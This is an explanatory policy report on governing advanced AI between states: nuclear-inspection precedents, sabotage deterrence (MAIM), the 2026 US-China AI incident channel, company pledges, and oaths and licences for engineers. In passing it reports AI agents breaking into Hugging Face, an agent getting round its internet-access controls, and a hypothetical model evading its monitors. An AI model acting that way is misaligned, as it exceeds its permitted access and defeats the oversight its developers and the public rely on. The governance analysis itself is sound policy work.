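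In November 2026 IAEA inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not rule out diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes over 200 kg is still at one site but has not been able to check for about 18 months. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only after attacks and threats end, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

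The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But since the attacks, the inspectors no longer know how much enriched uranium Iran has.

### Whether a response can come in time

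The Security Council has never responded quickly to a nuclear violation.

| Case | Evidence of a violation | Report to the Security Council | First UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | February 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran | August 2002 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Syria's reactor | April 2008 | June 2011 | None |

These delays were bearable, if only just, because making a bomb also takes years. The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and limited its uranium stock and centrifuges so that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, a period specialists call the breakout time. Other governments would have had most of that year to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack.

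Nobody knows the breakout time for AI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that he thinks a small but important change might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months.

The IAEA Board took 454 days to get from its finding on Iran in June 2025 to its report to the Security Council. In that time, a company could complete five in a row of the forbidden training runs from the earlier examples, each of which uses 10^26 operations and occupies 32,000 chips for 90 days. Each run produces a file, and a government that wants to undo the violation has to find every copy. The Hugging Face intrusion was even quicker, and had been over for about a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

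Governments could speed up the response by agreeing on penalties in advance, as they did with snapback. They could also set limits that a country would break long before it put anyone in danger. Building a large data centre takes a year or more and is visible in satellite images, so a ban on undeclared data centres would give governments much more warning than a ban on a dangerous model. But such early limits would also forbid many harmless projects, just as a 3.67% limit on enrichment rules out the uranium that some research reactors need.

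### Chips, cloud services and trade

Most AI proposals, including Belfield's, rely on withholding chips as the penalty, which works slowly. Suppose a country owns a million chips and plans to buy 500,000 more over the next year. If its suppliers cut it off, it will end the year with a third less computing power than it had planned. But the forbidden run needs only 3% of the chips it already owns, so the cutoff would not interrupt the run.

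The threat also loses its force once a government has carried it out. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to withhold, though it could offer to lift the restrictions as a reward.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses both bans on chip shipments and chips that disable themselves. A switch inside the chips would work even on those already delivered. It might suit exports to small countries, but a major power would be unlikely to run its economy on hardware that a rival could turn off. Criminals might also learn to use the switch, given the poor security record of existing chip features.

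Cutting off cloud access is faster, since the provider can close a customer's account the same day. This penalty affects companies and countries that rent computing power abroad, but it would not affect a violator with its own data centres.

Trade penalties are the core of Trager and colleagues' plan. They can reach any country that exports, but the case of Iran shows their limits. UN sanctions were in place for more than eight years before they helped produce a nuclear deal, and American sanctions in 2018 helped undo it.

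The quickest remedy is to shut down the data centre. A government can order its own companies to stop and can cut off their electricity, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would oblige it to. This works against a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. If the government backs the project, outsiders can shut the data centre down only by attacking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI accepted this in a 2023 article for TIME, arguing that members of an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

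### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang propose a system based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would respond with covert sabotage and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

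The main attraction of the basic version here is that it needs no treaty or vote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like it may arise by default, citing precedents such as the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The paper adds that the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

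Critics doubt that either condition holds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that states would find it too hard to tell when to strike. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line, meaning thousands of AIs that design their successors without human help. Companies are approaching this gradually, so a rival would struggle to tell when they had crossed the line. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar complaint. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where everyone would recognise the attack that calls for a response.

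Sabotage may also do too little damage. A developer whose model has been corrupted can restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has watched, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going.

A related objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses it, so the threat adds almost nothing to the cost of trying. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let dominance be worth 100 to a state and the project cost 5. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, the state can expect

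0.2 × 100 − 5 = +15

from going ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to make the attempt a bad bet. Now suppose that its rivals also inflict damage worth 20 on something else whenever they sabotage the project:

0.2 × 100 − 5 − 0.8 × 20 = −1

This is just enough to deter the state. But the rivals are now threatening its ports or power stations, and the danger of war is much greater. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. (A state that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would value success at less than 100, which would make it easier to deter.)

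Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project in advance, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague, like American threats to respond to a devastating cyberattack. And they argue that much of the danger comes from the race itself, since states would be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence even without a written doctrine.

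That last point is persuasive, but their answer to RAND is less so. They say that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. In the example, this raises the cost above 5, but the protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles is left, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But laboratories need strong security to keep criminals from stealing their models, and much of that security would also keep saboteurs out.

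Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China and the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet its enemies still lost track of its uranium.

Some researchers at RAND therefore want to lower the stakes instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country's AI systems resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough is less frightening and an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. These measures would help keep the peace between rivals, but would give them no way to stop a project whose own makers might lose control of it.

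### A violator with a veto

The hardest case is a violation by the United States or China, because either could veto Security Council sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Russia used its veto in February 2022 to block a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine.

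Snapback would not solve this. Other governments could agree to automatic penalties, but chip bans and trade penalties are weak against these two countries. Both also have nuclear weapons, so nobody can credibly threaten to bomb their data centres.

The United States and Russia could respond in kind to each other's violations of New START. In June 2023, four months after Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on weapons. The loss of transparency was tolerable because each had so many warheads that the other could not gain much by cheating for a year or two. In AI, a government that learned of a secret training run could resume its own, but it might already be too far behind, and two unrestricted projects are more dangerous than one.

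Reciprocity works better for small or ambiguous breaches. Under START I, American and Soviet (later Russian) officials settled disputes in a confidential commission that usually met several times a year. An AI agreement would need a similar commission for cases such as a company blaming unexplained computing on inefficient engineers. A public accusation then could wreck the agreement over an honest mistake.

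### Inspection without enforcement

Wasil and Brundage both think an inspection agency is worth having, but neither expects it to resolve a crisis. Wasil sees its main role as providing trustworthy information, while governments have to supply the will to act, which comes and goes. Brundage adds that most countries already agree on a lot, such as that AI shouldn't escape control or help terrorists make pathogens. If an agency confirmed that everyone met minimum standards, competitors would be reassured that they could meet them too without falling behind.

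The most useful thing an agency could do between Washington and Beijing may be to detect a breach early enough for the other side to react. Its inspectors would not have to punish anyone, because each government would stay within the limits for as long as it believed the other did.

Brundage describes a "last mile" problem that would limit their findings. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments still seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. An inspector of AI companies might track the ten largest data centres and still miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. Brundage hopes that AI auditors could eventually help with this.

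He also wrote that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. That has since become less true. By September 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna was calling the agency's reporting "unobjective" and "politically influenced", and Russia and China had voted against the resolution based on it. An agency's reputation for neutrality can suffer when its findings come just before an attack, whatever the inspectors intended.

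Wasil thinks an AI agreement should give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, perhaps in a joint laboratory. It would not have to be permanent, and he mentions 10, 30 or 50 years as possibilities. The Iran deal had intrusive inspections and a way around the Security Council veto, but the United States left 28 months after it took effect.

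## Hotlines, incident notices and voluntary pledges

Some agreements between rivals have neither inspectors nor penalties. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures, such as a direct line between leaders, notice before a missile test, or a rule about how warships behave near each other. They are meant to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, not to prove that the other side is keeping its promises. They require little, so governments that agree on little else can accept them. The agreement the United States and China reached on AI in 2026 is of this kind.

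### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had his answer read on Radio Moscow because that was quicker.

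The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Each side typed in its own language, and written messages gave translators time to work and avoided misheard remarks. Operators sent test messages every hour.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers and could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the planes were going to investigate.

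A hotline can carry threats as quickly as reassurance. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson moved US warships closer to Syria.

### Accidents and incidents at sea

The hotline left each leader to decide what was worth a message. A September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required notification in specific cases. Each country had to notify the other immediately if an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.

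There is little public evidence that the first two duties ever made a difference. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed exercise data into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing, and stood down. After the error became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter an alarmed complaint. The 1971 text mentions unidentified objects and interference, so a government could argue that it did not cover a fault in the government's own computer.

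The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s harassing each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It set no minimum distance. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints, with few diplomats involved.

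By the US Navy's count, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of that fall. But the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad, which suggests that both navies found them useful. The agreement did not help when a clash was deliberate. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

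Both sides wanted to avoid collisions, so neither gained much by cheating. A captain could also see whether the other ship was following the rules, which is much harder with software.

### The AI incident channel of September 2026

An episode from the spring of 2026 shows why the two governments might want something similar for AI. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine intelligence about the cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. (The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the reporting is CNN's.)

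Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May. Asked what guardrails he had in mind, Trump answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

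The agreement followed within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House's account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two items in *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

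The United States and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and the Chinese accounts still use "AI". The wording matters because a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could be taken to exclude a case where an ordinary chatbot misreads a ship's cargo.

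A more important difference concerns the pace of development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down. Xi said in Washington that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. He did not ask for a slowdown, so Trump may be right that China does not want one, but Xi's remarks did not endorse leaving everything as it is. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

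Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit on 10 November. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

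Six days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued new export rules. Global Times (2026) reported that the rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China without importing chips, and the rules are meant to prevent this. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

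Keeping chips out of the AI dialogue probably helped it survive this quarrel. It also means the dialogue omits the hardware that inspectors would have to count and the main reward Washington could offer for accepting inspection.

China published its account of the meeting between Xi and Trump the same day. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The White House had published nothing when NDTV reported on the talks, so the American account comes from officials' remarks afterwards.

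Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

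On the same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. The two statements are consistent if he accepts rules agreed between two governments but rejects those set by a world body. He has not said what the guardrails are.

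| Claim | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Xinhua, September |
| A channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Xinhua, September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as something he expected | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| AI must stay under human control | Bessent's speech, in similar words | Xi, in the Shenzhen readout |
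| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump to reporters, 20 November | Not in the Shenzhen readout |

Only the first two rows rest on documents from both governments. The 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI may well be real, since Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but is less well documented. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

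Requiring that humans be "involved" is also a weak safeguard. The near-boarding in the Middle East would have satisfied the rule, because humans took part at every stage. An analyst asked the chatbot, officers read the report, and crews were ready to go aboard. Somebody found the error by rechecking the evidence, which nothing in Bessent's account requires.

### What the channel still lacks

The announcements do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats, which leaves each government to decide which of its own incidents qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion in July was an attack by one American company's agents on another company, and Washington could reasonably have decided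 that it did not need to notify Beijing. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have wanted to be notified within the hour.

The governments have not announced a deadline for giving notice either. The 1971 agreement required notice "immediately", which was realistic because armies watch their nuclear weapons closely. But a government usually learns of an AI accident from the company responsible, if the company knows. OpenAI took more than a week to trace the July break-in to its own models.

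Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose software from a rival country breaks into a power company, and the victim's government thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack is deliberate. The rival would send a notice after 90% of real accidents, and would send a false one to cover 30% of deliberate attacks. After a notice, the chance of a deliberate attack is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

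and after silence it is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%.

So the channel is useful even though the rival sometimes lies. But if the rival learns of only a third of its accidents in time, it sends a notice after 30% of accidents, the same rate as for attacks, and the victim's estimate stays at 20% whether or not a notice arrives. A channel between governments is of little use until each government requires its own companies to report accidents quickly.

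The announced channel does not include inspection. A government that received a notice could not ask to see the logs, so it would have to trust the explanation or rely on its own intelligence. The Cold War hotline had the same limit, although a Soviet admiral could at least observe where American planes went.

A hotline also depends on someone answering it. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and for hours Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both countries had official channels for such incidents. Talks on AI have had a similar problem. When the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls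 a mismatch.

The yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement suggest a remedy. If the same engineers and officials from both countries met regularly to go through real cases, they could use that experience to settle what counts as an incident, and they would know whom to call. The new dialogue could become such a meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

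### Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators

While the two governments discussed a channel, the heads of American AI companies made promises about their own laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic dated 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company in the post.

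Embedded evaluators could see far more than visitors. An outside evaluator based at OpenAI might have heard over lunch about the agents' messages, weeks before the July break-in. The researchers invited in afterwards had only a few days.

The nearest precedent for a company's pledge to host outside evaluators is the INF Treaty, under which monitors lived beside missile plants. Neither government could send those monitors home without breaking the treaty, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave or keep them away from its most important project. The value of the pledge therefore depends on whether the evaluators choose what to examine, whether they can publish without permission, and whether anyone outside is told if the company cuts their access.

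The second step is harder because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Not all of them want to slow down, either. Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

OpenAI did slow down that month, but because of its own accidents rather than any agreement. It paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the controls on its internet access, and it shelved a release planned for October, according to the Associated Press and Reuters. Both decisions set back OpenAI's own work, which makes them better evidence of good faith than a post on social media, but OpenAI could reverse them on its own.

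### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, its commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

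These commitments resemble the American rules for company accounts enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Voluntary good behaviour failed badly in accounting. The energy company Enron had a board committee and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then required the board's audit committee to hire the auditor, created a public body to inspect audit firms, and made executives who knowingly sign false accounts liable to up to 20 years in prison. The accord includes a committee and an auditor but has no penalties.

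AI companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made since 2023. The best company scored 83%, but the average was just over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. The scores count only what companies made public, so a firm with excellent but secret security would also get zero, though this matters little to an outsider deciding whether to trust its pledge.

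Financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards that took decades to write. No equivalent exists yet for frontier AI laboratories, so an auditor can report whether a laboratory follows its own controls but has no agreed measure of whether those controls are good enough.

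## Oaths and licences for AI developers

The companies that made the pledges and the accord of September 2026 can drop them. An older proposal places the duty on individual developers, through an oath or a revocable licence. Its supporters nearly always cite medicine, where doctors usually have both.

### What binds a doctor

The Hippocratic oath is about 2,400 years old. In the Greek text, a doctor swears by Apollo and other gods to help the sick, never to harm them, and to keep their secrets. He will not give anyone a deadly drug, even on request, or help a woman have an abortion. He also promises to leave surgery for bladder stones to specialists and to teach his own teacher's sons for free. D'Agostino (2022) points out in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* that the oath doesn't contain the words "first, do no harm", though it expresses the idea.

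Modern versions leave out much of this. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, first adopted in 1948, has no gods in it and since 2017 has included respect for patients' autonomy, which the Greek text does not mention. The American doctor Louis Lasagna's 1964 version adds a promise to admit ignorance and ask colleagues for help. When Robert Orr and colleagues surveyed 150 American and Canadian medical schools in 1993, only 14% of the oaths in use forbade euthanasia and 8% forbade abortion.

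The Greek text of the Hippocratic Oath sets no penalty except that an oath-breaker should lose his good name. Today doctors face penalties under other rules. Suppose a surgeon operates drunk and injures a patient. The patient can sue for malpractice, and the court will ask whether a competent surgeon would have behaved this way. The hospital can bar the surgeon from its operating theatres. The state medical board can investigate, hold a hearing and take away the surgeon's licence. None of them has to prove that the surgeon broke an oath, and a surgeon who never swore one would face the same penalties.

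The history of American medicine suggests that the Hippocratic oath achieved little on its own. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) reports that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and carried on. So many patients sued that doctors themselves began to campaign for compulsory licences and longer training.

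Licences didn't prevent every abuse either. From 1932 to 1972, American government doctors studied Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without offering them available treatment or obtaining their informed consent.

### From Rotblat to the Oxford Oath

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up building a bomb. The project continued without him. He later helped to run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) called for ethical guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath", and for scientists to expose harmful research that governments or companies concealed. He warned that those who did so could suffer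 greatly for it, and mentioned Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison.

Rotblat repeated the call at the Royal Society in London two years later, according to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* (1997). He wrote that an oath would at least have symbolic value and might make young scientists think about wider issues. In 1999 he backed a pledge by the American student branch of Pugwash, whose signatories promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

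In a 2002 essay for the Nobel Prize website, the biologist Lewis Wolpert objected that scientific knowledge is neutral and that nobody can predict its uses. The biologists who put cell nuclei into frogs' eggs in the 1960s wanted to know whether genes switch off for good, and discovered cloning by accident. Wolpert also asked what would have happened if Western scientists had refused to build the atom bomb and Germany had built one. He denied that any group of experts has the right to make ethical decisions for the public.

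Wolpert's first argument doesn't apply to AI engineers, because he accepts that ethical questions arise once somebody makes a product. AI companies also make his second argument, about racing a rival. The third is a serious objection to an oath, because each engineer would act on a private conscience that the public never chose. It is weaker against a licence if members of the public help to write the rules.

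The idea reached AI in January 2018, when Brad Smith and Harry Shum of Microsoft wrote in the foreword to a company book, *The Future Computed*, that an oath for coders could make sense. They didn't draft one, but Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, did that March by adapting Lasagna's text. D'Agostino later asked researchers and technology executives what they thought. One dismissed an oath as a "feel good" tactic, while another thought it a step in the right direction because AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most.

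In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025), the surgeon Dana Suskind offers a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She presents its nine promises as a starting point for people who know the field better.

The Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners comes from theologians. In *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, Drake (2026) writes that people in the AI industry approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance, and the idea of an oath, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had also proposed, came up. Lyndon Drake, a priest and former Barclays Capital banker, leads the work. In El País' *El reverendo que quiere poner límites a la IA* (2026), he calls the oath a compass rather than a brake on innovation. By June 2026 the group had opened a letter of support for signature but was still reflecting on the oath itself. The draft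 lets people swear in the presence of God or "in the light of truth and my conscience".

### An order to release a model that failed its test

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives untrained people real help in making a pathogen, which is a failed safety test under the company's own rules. A competitor has just released a similar model. A manager tells an engineer to release the new model on Friday anyway.

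| Text | Most relevant promises | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Student Pugwash pledge, 1999 | Not to work for a purpose intended to harm; to consider the ethics before acting | Think it over. The company wants to make money and doesn't intend any harm, so she may release the model |
| Etzioni, 2018 | To take care in matters of life and death; to put human concerns above technical ones | Take care, and probably argue for a delay |
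| Suskind, 2025 | To ask who bears the risks; to seek people's long-term health over short-term gain | Ask the question before release, and presumably oppose the release |
| Oxford Oath, draft | To build with restraint; to be honest about her work | Never claim that the model passed, and hold back as far as she can |

Suskind's oath would give a firmer answer if the model had instead failed a test by evading its monitors. Engineers who take the oath promise, "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed," so they would have to stop work on such a model. Read literally, the promise also forbids publishing any model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies, so many engineers who consider open models a public good could not swear it.

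The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is the most realistic about an engineer's position. The open letter, which serves as the oath's preamble, says that signatories in a conflict with their profession "will exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and that people differ widely in their power to change things or speak out. Drake points out that most people who work in AI are not leaders of the industry. The drawback of the letter's wording is that an engineer who stays silent can say that silence was the wise course.

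None of the four texts specifies whom the engineer should tell, what happens if the manager overrules her, or how bad a test result has to be before she should act. Drake hopes that an AI oath could last for centuries, as the Hippocratic oath has, and a text meant to last that long can hardly name a test that may be obsolete in a year. The specific parts of the Hippocratic oath, such as leaving bladder stones to specialists, have aged worst. The detailed rules therefore have to go in separate documents that people can revise, as they do in medicine with hospital policies and professional guidelines.

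### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, names her proposal after the oath but calls for the system of licensing and malpractice that goes with it. She blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. One of her examples is the rush to diagnose COVID-19 with AI. A review of 62 models for detecting or predicting the disease from chest scans found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some tools of this kind. She argues that if engineers needed licences, basic errors in a life-or-death system would be malpractice.

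Sharma wants this in addition to ordinary regulation, which she considers too slow and too short of experts to work alone. Lawsuits can also fail, because a victim may be unable to show how an opaque system caused the harm.

Under her plan, universities would teach a fairly standard curriculum, including safety and ethics, which few AI degrees require today. Graduates would then have to show their competence to a licensing board before building commercial AI products. US states usually issue professional licences, but she wants a single federal board because AI products cross state lines. Half the board's members would come from outside the profession, to prevent engineers from running it for their own benefit.

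The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model clearly does, but collecting the data for it or testing it might not. Professional associations and the board would then write technical and ethical standards. Sharma wants these to be far more detailed than today's codes for computing, and points to the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public comment.

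Anyone could complain to the board about an engineer. The board would investigate and hold a hearing, with a right of appeal. Penalties would range from a fine or extra training to loss of the licence. AI specialists can earn close to a million dollars a year, so a fine might not trouble them much, but losing the right to work would. In case the board was too lenient, a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.

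People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice. The court would compare the engineer's decisions with what competent peers customarily do, which would protect careful engineers from juries that expect perfection. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

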